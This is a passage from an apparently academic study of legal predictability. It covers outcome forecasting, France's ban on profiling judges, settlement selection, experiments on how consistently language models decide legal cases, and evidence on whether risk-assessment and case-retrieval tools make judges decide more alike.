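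Godefroy and colleagues add that a judge who is given an average may be tempted to copy it, whereas a spread has to be interpreted. They also acknowledge that the spread reflects both differences between judges and uncertainty about facts that the list of factors leaves out. If the second woman has a serious illness that is not on the list, her real chance of a high award may be much better than half.

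### France's ban on profiling judges

A forecaster could narrow the range by finding out which judge will hear the case, but in France that can be a crime. The justice reform law of 23 March 2019 made court decisions more widely available as public data, but it forbids anyone to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. A French version of Stiglitz's model, which learns the habits of named justices, would almost certainly break this law.

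France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban two days before the law took its final form. It explained that legislators wanted to prevent profiling that could put pressure on judges or lead litigants to choose their court strategically. Profiles could also be statistically misleading. French judges often decide in panels and do not publish dissents, so a judgment does not show how each of them voted, and a judge's profile could include decisions that she opposed.

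But the ban also makes it harder to discover unfairness. Researchers found the differences between Miami's asylum judges only by comparing individuals. Lawyers who regularly appear before the same judges will learn their habits anyway, but newcomers cannot legally buy statistics about those habits. The ban's effect on forecasting probably varies by field. It may be small in civil cases like those Lera and colleagues studied, and large wherever one judge alone decides whom to believe. The ban still allows forecasters to model a court as a whole, as the French method does.

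A narrower law could have let researchers compare judges under code names and banned only the publication or sale of personal profiles. That would have protected judges from most public pressure without hiding large differences between them, although people who knew the court might still have guessed the judges' identities.

### Disputes that never reach a judge

Forecast scores also depend on which disputes people bring to court and refuse to settle. In 1984 the American scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the parties go to trial when they disagree enough about the plaintiff's chances. Suppose £100,000 is at stake, and a trial would cost each side £10,000. The plaintiff puts her chance at 70 per cent, so she expects £60,000 after costs and will not settle for less. The defendant puts it at 40 per cent, so he expects a trial to cost him £50,000 in all and will not pay more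 than that to settle. If both accept a reliable forecast that her chance is 55 per cent, she will take anything above £45,000 and he will pay anything up to £65,000, so they can settle.

Parties are most likely to disagree like this when a case is close, so trials contain an unusually large share of hard cases. Better forecasts can increase that share. If 800 of 1,000 disputes are clear and 200 are hard, and all of them would once have gone to trial, hard cases would have made up 20 per cent of trials. If forecasts now lead the parties in 700 of the clear disputes to settle, 100 clear cases and 200 hard ones remain, and the share of hard cases rises to 67 per cent.

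If 800 of 1,000 disputes are clear and 200 are hard, an observer who correctly predicts 95 per cent of the clear ones and 60 per cent of the hard ones scores 88 per cent overall. If the parties to 700 of the clear disputes know enough to avoid a trial, her score on the remaining 300 is about 72 per cent. The courts then look much less predictable, although no dispute has become harder to foresee. Court decisions can therefore be hard to predict even when legal certainty outside court is high, as Hayek suspected.

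Stiglitz used his model to look for this kind of selection. Most of the estimated chances of reversal were somewhat above 50 per cent, and few cases were near-certain losers. He takes this as broad support for Priest and Klein. But a calibrated model that barely distinguished between cases would also give most of them middling chances. The Supreme Court also chooses its own cases, and tends to choose those it may want to reverse.

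The civil cases fit the theory only partly. Lera and colleagues found that settlement was most common at fairly low to moderate levels of uncertainty, where more than half of the documents came from cases that settled. Only about a quarter of the most predictable documents came from such cases. Many clear cases probably end without any bargaining, for instance when a debtor never replies to the claim and the court rules against him. Part of the pattern also results from how the researchers measured uncertainty, since near-certain forecasts usually predicted a win or a loss rather than a settlement. In routine state cases, a company often sues someone who has no lawyer, so accurate forecasts may mostly help the side that already has the advantage.

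### An outcome without reasons

Like a settlement, a forecast gives a result without a judgment that explains the law. In *Thompson v. United States*, one of Stiglitz's test cases, a man appealed his conviction for making false statements to a federal banking agency. The Supreme Court reversed the decision because the statute covers false statements but not merely misleading ones. Stiglitz's model wrongly predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would vote against the defendant, perhaps because they usually have little sympathy for people accused of crimes.

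Even with a perfect forecast, Thompson would have learned only that he was going to win. Another borrower, deciding how to answer her bank's question, needed to know that the case depended on the difference between "false" and "misleading", which she could learn from the judgment. A forecast based on similar cases can at least lead her lawyer to those cases and their reasoning. With only a percentage, she can decide whether to take a risk, but she cannot tell which words would make her answer lawful.

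## How consistently language models decide legal cases

If a language model decides a case, rather than predicting what a judge will decide, a litigant needs to know whether it would reach the same result each time. The result might change if the court repeated the question, reworded it, switched to another company's model or a newer version of the same one, or heard a better advocate on the other side. Researchers have tested all of these changes, though rarely on the same models and often on non-legal questions.

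### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The most favourable evidence comes from an experiment designed for human judges. In 2017 and 2018, Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann gave 61 US federal judges a fictional lawsuit. A woman had been severely injured in a car that her friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. Each judge had 50 minutes to read the file and decide which state's law applied.

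Klerman and Spamann varied three details. The first was whether the judge sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived when the accident happened. The second detail was whether the accident took place in Kansas or Nebraska. The friends always lived in the other state, so Wyoming and South Dakota law always led to opposite answers. The third was whether Parker or Rodgers was more sympathetic. For instance, one might be a paramedic and the other a drug dealer. These choices produced eight versions of the case, each with an answer the researchers had designated as correct in advance.

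The judges gave the expected answer 52 per cent of the time. Posner and Saran then ran each version of the same files 25 times through OpenAI's GPT-5, which gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or on either model. Both companies have since released newer models.

In Wyoming, 10 of 13 judges gave the expected answer, compared with 22 of 48 in South Dakota. This may be because Wyoming's law is a rule and South Dakota's is a standard, and rules constrain judges more. It may also be because Wyoming's law favours the place of the accident, while South Dakota's favours the shared home. A judge who ignored the law and always chose the state where the accident happened would score 100 per cent in Wyoming and zero in South Dakota, whichever state had the rule. To separate the two explanations, researchers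 would also need to test a state with a firm rule favouring the shared home and one with a loose standard favouring the place of the accident. The difference could also be due to chance, because the Wyoming group had only 13 judges.

Posner and Saran doubt that all the unexpected answers were errors. Under South Dakota's test, judges must consider the place of injury, the place of the careless conduct, the parties' homes and the centre of their relationship. An official comment on the test says only that the law of a shared home state is "likely" to prevail on damages. One judge chose Kansas law because the friends had rented the car and crashed in Kansas, and Parker had been treated there. That may have been a lawful use of discretion. Many judges also seem to have disliked the cap, since 69 per cent chose Nebraska law when the expected figure was 54 per cent.

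Discretion cannot, however, explain 14 of the 26 unexpected South Dakota decisions, in which the judge considered where the friends lived at the time of the lawsuit instead of the accident. This was clearly wrong. If the other 12 decisions were all lawful, the judges' score would rise to 44 out of 61, or 72 per cent. GPT-5's score would still be much higher, although the judges worked under time pressure and without their clerks.

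### A general on appeal

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a less ordinary case, an appeal by a general convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Spamann and Lars Klöhn had already given the case to 31 federal judges. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that the general had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that required this proof, and others one that did not. Depending on the version of the case, the general had either joined a reconciliation commission after the war or publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

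The judges gave the precedent little weight and were more lenient to the remorseful general. GPT-4o usually followed the precedent and ignored his character, as law students had done in another run of the experiment. When the precedent supported convicting the remorseful general, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40 per cent of the judges did. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so the judges could lawfully reject it. GPT-4o's resemblance to law students is also not clearly a strength, since few people would want a student to decide an appeal.

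Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They told it that real judges feel sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, but it still described the general's good works as irrelevant. When they asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 17 or 18 in every version of the case. GPT-4o was therefore much better at following precedent than at predicting whether judges would follow it.

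### The same question again

Occasion noise, the variation in one judge's decisions on the same case, is hard to measure in people because they may remember the case. A language model can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure its occasion noise by giving it the same case repeatedly.

In February 2025, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme reported in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* that three models from 2024 decided legal cases inconsistently. They took 500 federal appeals in which one of three judges had dissented, and reduced each to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They then asked each model who should win, 20 times per case, using identical text and settings meant to minimise randomness. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 named each party the winner at least once in 10.6 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 43 per cent, and Google's Gemini 1.5 in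 50.4 per cent. A legal expert who compared pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them, only different weights given to the competing interests.

This measure is strict, because one differing answer in 20 makes a question count as unstable. If a model favours one party 95 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one differing answer in 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A litigant whose case the model decides once would face only a 5 per cent risk of getting the less common answer, but she could not tell from a single confident opinion whether another 19 runs would have given the same answer.

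Newer models give the same answer more reliably when a task is repeated, at least on tasks other than deciding legal cases. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) asked six models to apply customer-support rules three times to the same conversations. Five of the six scored at least 0.85 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

But a model can also be consistently wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports a test on legal documents in which the language model Astra gave the same answer in every run to 28 of 30 questions, and six of those 28 answers were wrong. Posner and Saran found a more extreme case in GPT-4.1, which always chose the law of the friends' shared home and so scored 100 per cent in South Dakota and zero in Wyoming.

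### The same question in other words

Courts already have a practical reason to care about wording, because at least one judge has consulted a language model. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, heard a case about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered his installation of an in-ground trampoline. Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning and described doing so in a separate opinion. He reasoned that models train on everything from novels to gossip and can therefore offer "useful statistical predictions" about how ordinary people use words. In a later case about whether someone held at gunpoint has been "physically restrained", he made the more modest claim that models could supplement dictionaries and other traditional tools.

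*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 insurance disputes. It worded the question in nine ways, such as "is John covered?" and "do you agree that John is not covered?" Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict under every wording. With one large model, changing "covered" to "not covered" in the statement shifted the share of verdicts for the policyholder by more than 40 percentage points. A lawyer could therefore try different wordings until one produced the answer her client wanted.

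These results are only weak evidence about the best current systems, because most of the models were small or had received little training beyond their initial training on a large amount of text. The researchers chose them because Newsom's argument relied on the quantity of that text. Some of the wordings, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered, would confuse people too. GPT-4, the most advanced model tested, gave the same verdict under at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the disputes.

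Later tests found models more consistent, but the results varied. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), models from five families gave the same verdict on both wordings in nine or ten out of ten pairs of moral dilemmas. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared 25 models that grade other models' answers. Rewording the instructions reduced agreement on all four tasks, even after the researchers accounted for the variation that occurs when the instructions stay the same. Posner and Saran also reworded GPT-5's instructions in the car accident case, and it still gave the expected answer every time. Rewording probably affects models' decisions less when the law and the case file clearly support one outcome.

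A model's verdict can depend as much on the text around a rule as on the wording of the question. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked six models whether AI replies broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's guidelines for its own models. In one reply, an AI told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it was given all 57 rules together. The verdict on the rules together contradicted the verdicts on each rule separately in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of cases with two rules, and in 40 to 80 per cent with all 57.

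Part of that increase arises because a single finding of a violation is enough to condemn a reply, so checking the rules separately gives a model more chances to raise a false alarm. A model that wrongly reported a violation in 1 per cent of checks would have about a 44 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 57 checks. But Liao and colleagues also compared the verdicts rule by rule, which avoids this problem, and found a significant change in between 65 and 79 per cent of the rules, nearly always towards leniency.

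Lawyers also read a statute as a whole, so a neighbouring provision can properly narrow the one in dispute. The court is then expected to identify that provision and explain its effect. The models made such adjustments without explaining them, sometimes to rules that OpenAI treats as among its most important. Nobody has yet shown that this happens with statutes, but a real case file can easily contain more than 57 provisions.

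### Another model, or next year's

Answers differ more between models than within a single model. On Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's hard questions, each pair of the three models agreed 70 to 79 per cent of the time. In the customer-support test, average agreement between models from different companies ranged from 0.55 to 0.78 on the scale described above, and was higher when the models had to write reasons before giving a verdict.

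People may decide legal cases less consistently than language models. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that people disagreed with one another much more than models did on a legal task, and that results converged across model families, settings and wordings. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose cases in which judges had disagreed, so their questions do not allow a fair comparison between people and models.

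New versions do not improve steadily either. In the car accident experiment, GPT-4o gave the expected answer 90 per cent of the time, the later GPT-4.1 only 50 per cent, and GPT-5 100 per cent. All of GPT-4o's mistakes involved South Dakota. Suppose a Wyoming court had used each model in turn for accidents in Kansas, while Wyoming's law stayed the same. GPT-4o would have limited Parker's damages to $250,000, GPT-4.1 would have awarded $750,000, and GPT-5 would have limited them to $250,000 again.

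Human courts also change how they interpret the law, as in the case of Inés del Río Prada, but they usually announce the change in a published judgment. A software update may alter thousands of future decisions without anyone intending it or noticing. A court could keep using one version of a model, but only while the company offers it. Google withdrew the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro during one research project on legal argument, and the researchers had to continue with its successor.

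### A better advocate

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 cases that had divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 models or settings acted as judges. The researchers assigned the advocates to the parties at random, so each advocate should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered.

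Stronger advocates typically won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63 to more than 90 per cent of the time. At the top of the typical range, a party's average chance of winning is 71 per cent with the stronger advocate and 29 per cent against it, a difference of 42 percentage points. At the bottom, the difference is 16 points.

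The right to a hearing would be pointless if argument could never change a judge's mind, and contestability, in Hildebrandt's sense, also depends on judges being open to persuasion. An advocate who finds a relevant precedent that the judge has missed should improve her chances, but it is a defect if she wins because her prose is smoother. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate these effects by giving an advocate model a summary of the arguments from the real case and setting it against the same model without the summary. The model with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but mostly by small margins. Legal content therefore played some part, but the experiment does not show how much of the rest was style.

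Judging which argument is better is also hard. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, and would have agreed on about 90 by guessing. No human judges took part, so the study cannot show that models are easier to sway than people.

Other effects are plainly defects. Reversing the order in which the parties and their arguments appeared changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials. A small version of GPT-5 with little time to reason did worst. It had also seemed the hardest to persuade, apparently because it could barely distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11 per cent of trials when it received only an argument for the opposite side. When it first saw its own earlier decision and then received the same argument as a reply, it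 changed its decision in 55 per cent. A court could reduce the order effect by running each case both ways and sending it to a person if the results differed. It could also not let one party argue with the model alone.

### Steady application or false certainty

On one reading of this evidence, models apply settled law more consistently than judges do. The Wyoming results support this well. The rule was clear and GPT-5 applied it in every run, but two judges invoked public policy to avoid it because they objected to the cap. Someone relying on a clear rule would have been safer with GPT-5 than with those judges.

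On a less favourable reading, models make open questions look settled. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the ways in which people normally argue about what the term means. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depicted "sex acts", after a new state law prohibited such books. A yes or no from ChatGPT does not show that the Bible is a borderline case.

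Courts also have to choose one meaning, because one side must win. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that people can identify who made a court's choice and trace the reasons for it, and that the losing side can appeal. A judge can also decide a case narrowly and leave the wider question open. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry even when all models agree, because the agreement may make it seem that only one answer was ever reasonable.

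GPT-5's results in South Dakota fit both readings. It chose the law of the shared home 100 times out of 100, although Posner and Saran think the standard permits another answer. If South Dakota's courts announced that they would use GPT-5, people there could foresee the result much better than they can with human judges, even though both decisions would still be lawful within Kelsen's frame. People would have false certainty if they took the 100 identical answers as proof that the law allowed no other.

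GPT-5's opinions took some account of opposing arguments. One explained why a precedent that favoured the law of the place of the accident did not apply. A court could also require the model to set out the losing party's strongest case and say whether the law would have allowed that party to win. Repeated runs can reveal doubt, as they did with the models of 2024, but agreement between runs is weak evidence that an answer is correct, since GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer about Wyoming in every run. *Generative Gap Filling* argues that researchers can measure a model's uncertainty so that courts can decide when to rely on it, but notes that two measures of confidence disagreed sharply in another researcher's work.

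### One model for every court

If every court used the same version of one model, the same file would nearly always produce the same decision. The outcome of an asylum case in Miami would no longer depend on which judge heard it. But if that model were GPT-4.1, every Wyoming court would make the same mistake, and an appeal would not correct it if the appeal court used the same model. This is the "loop" Markou describes. When human judges disagree, people can at least see that the question is difficult.

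A single model would also be easy to exploit. A company could test a thousand versions of an argument on it and file the one that won most often, while a poorer opponent might file her first draft. Equal access to the model would help only if both sides could afford to use it equally.

If each court chose its own model, the result would again depend on which court heard the case. At the agreement rates Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found, two people with identical hard cases would get opposite results from different models 21 to 30 per cent of the time. Majority voting among several models could correct errors peculiar to one model, but it would help less with errors the models shared. The three models agreed with one another far more often than with the courts, so shared errors may be common.

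Human courts get what uniformity they have from appeals and precedents, which work even when judges think differently. Courts that used different models could do the same. When two models disagreed about South Dakota's standard, a human appeal court could settle the question and require that every model be given its ruling. GPT-5's record suggests that a good model would follow a clear ruling. But each ruling would add to the list of rules the models had to apply, and Liao and colleagues found that contradictions increase as that list grows.

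## Whether predictive tools make judges decide more alike

Courts that give judges a decision aid often hope it will make decisions more uniform. In a policy brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) describe the hope that risk assessment will "standardize decisions" about detention and sentencing. They add that the effect depends on how judges use the tools.

A tool can be accurate without making judges decide more alike, and researchers have mostly studied accuracy. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the research by three questions: how well the tools predict, how they compare with unaided judges, and how they affect judges' decisions. A study could answer all three without showing whether two judges who use the same tool decide more alike.

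### How advice narrows or widens the gap

Suppose each judge forms her own view of the right sentence and then moves part of the way towards the tool's figure. If w is the weight she gives the tool,

final sentence = (1 − w) × her own view + w × the tool's figure.

If two judges would give 30 and 50 months, and each gives a tool's suggestion of 40 a weight of w = 0.3, they impose 33 and 47 months, so the gap falls from 20 months to 14. Every gap shrinks to (1 − w) of its former size, and the variance, which depends on squared distances, shrinks to (1 − w)². At w = 0.3, the variance falls to 0.49 of its former size, or about half. In the 1981 survey of federal judges, the same weight would have reduced system noise from 3.4 years to about 2.4.

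A badly biased tool can make judges' sentences just as uniform as an accurate one can. If the tool suggested 10 months instead of 40, the two judges would impose 24 and 38 months. Both sentences would be nine months shorter, but the gap between them would still be 14 months.

The calculation assumes that all judges give the tool the same weight. Suppose two judges would both give 40 months and the tool suggests 20. If one follows it completely and the other ignores it, their sentences differ by 20 months, although they agreed before they saw the advice. More generally, if the weights are unrelated to the judges' own views, the variance of the final sentences is

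average of (1 − w)² × original variance + variance of w × (advice − judges' average view)².

Suppose the sentences judges would give without the tool average 40 months with a standard deviation of 10, so the variance is 100. Half of the judges ignore the tool and half give it a weight of 0.6, so the weights have an average of 0.3 and a variance of 0.09. If the tool suggests 40 months, the variance of the sentences falls to 58. If it suggests 10 months, the variance rises to 58 + 0.09 × 30² = 139. Advice is therefore most likely to divide judges when it is far from the sentences they would have given without it.

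### The trial in Dane County

There are good reasons to expect a shared tool to make judges somewhat more consistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which found that bail judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk of misconduct nearly as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges detained more people at every level of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous. Judges would avoid this if they all ranked defendants by the same score and used that ranking to decide.

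A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk assessment tool that the judge was free to ignore. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial as the first randomised test of such a tool in a real criminal court. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge can require cash bail or release the defendant on a signature bond, a signed promise to return. Court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number was even.

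Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the first 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases with the printout and 69.9 per cent of cases without it. The printout therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, as if the judge had given way in about one in five of the cases where she would have disagreed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but most of that agreement would probably have occurred without the printout. The share of defendants who had to post cash bail was almost the same, at 25.2 per cent without the printout and 25.6 per cent with it.

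The tool also made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. An error means releasing someone who goes on to offend or miss court, or setting cash bail for someone who would have done neither if released on a signature bond. Nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But because cases were randomised, those decided with the tool and those decided without it should contain about the same share of people who would misbehave if released. If the judge releases fewer of these people in one group, she must be setting bail for more of them. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference between the two error rates without knowing either rate.

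The trial measured the accuracy of decisions and did not test whether judges decided more alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a comparison of the same judge with and without the tool and give no figure for differences between judges. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. If this effect is real, the tool widened the gap between the sexes even though it does not use sex as a factor.

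The county could have achieved complete uniformity by always following the recommendation, but Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that this would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. They found the same for Llama 3, a 2024 language model that they had set to give the same answer whenever it received the same facts. Newer models might do better.

### Sentencing in Virginia

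Judges in Virginia differed in how much weight they gave a risk assessment tool. In the early 2000s the state began to provide risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, and those who scored below a cutoff were recommended for diversion, a punishment other than jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

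The score influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it. The score's influence seemed to decline over the years. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in the overall rate of imprisonment for these offenders and no robust evidence that they committed fewer new crimes.

A cutoff can make sentencing less uniform. Offenders one point apart are nearly alike, and without the tool they would probably have received similar sentences. The recommendation introduced a 23 per cent difference between them. A lawyer who knows the score can foresee that difference, so the tool may make sentencing more foreseeable but less uniform for similar offenders.

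Stevenson and Doleac also estimated how strongly individual judges responded to the cutoff, which is the closest these field studies come to measuring uniformity between judges. Judges responded differently to the tool, but the estimates don't show whether their sentences as a whole became more alike. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool affected racial disparities statewide, but the disparities grew in the courts where it seemed to matter most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient toward a white defendant with a high score than toward a black defendant with the same score.

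Judges can override a tool often and still be consistent with one another. Young people reoffend more often, so Virginia's tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the rise would have been 15 points. If most judges make the same allowance for youth, a lawyer can predict the override as easily as the score.

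Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. In interviews with Stevenson and Doleac, many Virginia judges said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. She found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed the consequences judges face for particular decisions. If so, judges who worry about re-election might give the advice more weight than judges with secure posts.

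### When judges override the tool

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied whether judges do better than an algorithm when they reject its recommendations. Their data came from a large mid-Atlantic US city that had used a bail tool for many years. For each judge, they compared the misconduct rate among released defendants with the rate that would have resulted if the tool had chosen the same share of defendants to release.

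Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to reject. The 10 per cent who beat the tool apparently did so by making good use of information it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or finances. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered only 62 judges, so only about six beat the tool.

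This study also measured accuracy, using a method that deliberately sets aside differences in severity. A judge who releases 60 per cent of defendants and a colleague who releases 90 per cent could both match the tool perfectly, because the researchers compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. The weaker and stronger judges were spread evenly across the range of release rates, so differences in severity persisted despite the tool. The study does not show how large those differences would have been without the tool.

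One result concerns consistency within a single judge. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges became more likely to detain other defendants with low risk scores, even though the earlier case gave them almost no information about these defendants. This inconsistency is a form of occasion noise, and it entered the decisions when judges overrode the tool.

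Barring judges from overriding the tool would have made decisions in this city more uniform and, for nine in ten judges, more accurate. In Dane County, the same ban would have led to more unnecessary bail. Whether courts should want this uniformity therefore depends on the tool.

A direct test of uniformity would need only a small change to the Dane County design. A court with forty judges could assign cases at random and show each judge the tool in half of her cases. If the judges' release rates were closer together in the cases with the tool than in those without it, the tool would have made their decisions more alike. Researchers would have to allow for chance, because a judge who releases 75 per cent of defendants in the long run will often be four points above or below that rate in a given 100 cases.

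American law does little to encourage such tests. In *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that rules on these tools often cover which facts a tool may use and how it treats different groups. They found little sign of rules requiring similar results for similar individuals, although the Supreme Court has long read the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection to mean that people in similar situations should be treated alike.

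### Pricing flats in Manhattan

The clearest evidence that advice can make people more consistent comes from outside the courts. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked 643 laypeople in the United States to estimate the prices of the same 30 flats in Manhattan and then review their answers. Those who reviewed them without help became no more consistent. Those who saw a statistical model's estimates, which were wrong by about $143,000 on average, moved about $122,000 closer to the group's average and about $105,000 closer to the true prices.

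These people gave the advice different weights. They moved 65 per cent of their estimates towards it, left 33 per cent unchanged and moved 2 per cent away from it. Nearly half of the estimates that moved towards the advice matched it exactly. The group still became more consistent, probably because the original estimates were widely spread and the advice was fairly good.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, by contrast, ran a pilot study on a task closer to judging, using data from the risk assessment system COMPAS. They gave people advice that was right only 58 per cent of the time. The advice had no significant overall effect on consistency, because it increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Agreement typically fell when people had started with the right answer and wrong advice led some of them to change it.

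Suppose ten judges would all release a defendant, so every pair of judges agrees. The tool wrongly recommends detention, and three judges follow it. Only 24 of the 45 pairs now agree, or 53 per cent. In another case the judges are split five to five, and three judges on one side switch to follow the tool's recommendation. The split is now eight to two, and the share of pairs that agree rises from 44 to 64 per cent. A tool that had both effects could change the outcome for many people while leaving average agreement about the same.

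*(De)Noise* also tested a subtler aid that might suit courts better. A program found pairs of flats that a participant had ranked differently from most people and showed them to her side by side, without any advice. Reviewing these pairs brought estimates about $26,000 closer to the group's average. Randomly chosen pairs had no such effect, and also telling participants which flat most people thought more expensive had no further effect.

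Developers can build such a program without knowing the true prices, which matters in sentencing because no later event reveals the correct sentence. A court could show a judge two of her own sentences and ask whether she thinks the burglar deserved a harsher sentence than the robber. But because the program chooses pairs on which the judge differs from the majority, it nudges her towards the majority's view. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that methods like this can silence minority views.

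### Court systems designed for uniformity

Risk scores are designed mainly to better predict what defendants will do, whereas China has built systems whose stated purpose is to make judges decide like cases alike. Since 2020 its Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for similar past cases in several situations, for instance when no clear rule applies. Judges seem to differ widely in how much they use the results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, cite research in which most Chinese judges said past cases played only a marginal role in their decisions, while some relied on them heavily.

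Wang and colleagues tested whether the search results influence sentences. They recruited 94 people with postgraduate training in criminal law, mostly students, and asked them to sentence offenders in four real cases: an injury, a robbery, a rape and a murder. Each participant saw six similar cases from a search system. The researchers had sorted the available cases by severity and showed some participants mostly lenient sentences and others mostly harsh ones, while a control group saw a balanced mix.

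Participants who saw examples of harsh sentences imposed significantly harsher sentences, while lenient examples had no significant effect. A search system might therefore bring judges' sentences closer together if every judge saw the same six cases, but it could push them apart if judges typed different search terms or used different software. The experiment measured how far the average sentence moved, so its results do not show whether participants who saw the same list agreed more with each other.

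In the injury case, some participants reacted in the opposite way. Ten people, none of whom had seen the mostly lenient list, chose supervision or short-term detention, which are lighter penalties than prison. In interviews, some said the offence looked much less serious than the cases the system had found. The same list of harsh cases can therefore lead some people to choose a harsher penalty and others a lighter one.

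Some Chinese courts go further and use deviation alerts. Their software compares a judge's draft with decisions in similar cases and warns her if the difference is too large. In some courts it also notifies her superiors. A judge whose superiors are notified has a reason to conform that the judge in Dane County lacked, so she may give the software's output much more weight. There are few reliable measurements of how the alerts affect sentences. Counting alerts would be a poor substitute, because a judge may change a draft to avoid one.

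In 2017, the French Ministry of Justice let judges at the appeal courts of Rennes and Douai try the commercial forecasting service Predictice. Xavier Ronsin, the president of the Rennes court, concluded that it added nothing useful to the search tools judges already had. The software treated words that often appeared in judgments as if they were the reasons for the result, and some of its estimates were absurd. Today's language models would probably make fewer such mistakes. The trial collected judges' opinions of the software but did not test whether their decisions became more alike. However, judges who distrust a tool will give it almost no weight and go on differing as before.

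### Forecasts that shape what they predict

A tool that made judges decide more alike might also make the law slow to change. Outcome prediction carries this risk more directly than risk assessment, because it learns from judges' decisions and then influences later ones.

Judges who follow a forecast help it come true, so it looks more accurate than it is. Suppose a tool predicts 40 months in a case where the judge would otherwise have given 20. If she gives the forecast a weight of 0.8, she imposes 36 months. The developer records an error of 4 months, although the forecast was 20 months above the sentence she would have given without it.

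Retraining can prolong the effect. Suppose judges used to give 40 months for an offence and all come to believe that 20 is right. The tool still suggests 40, so with w = 0.8 they impose 36. The developer retrains the tool on those rulings, it suggests 36, and the judges impose 32.8. In the next round they impose about 30.2. After n rounds the rulings reflect only

1 − wⁿ

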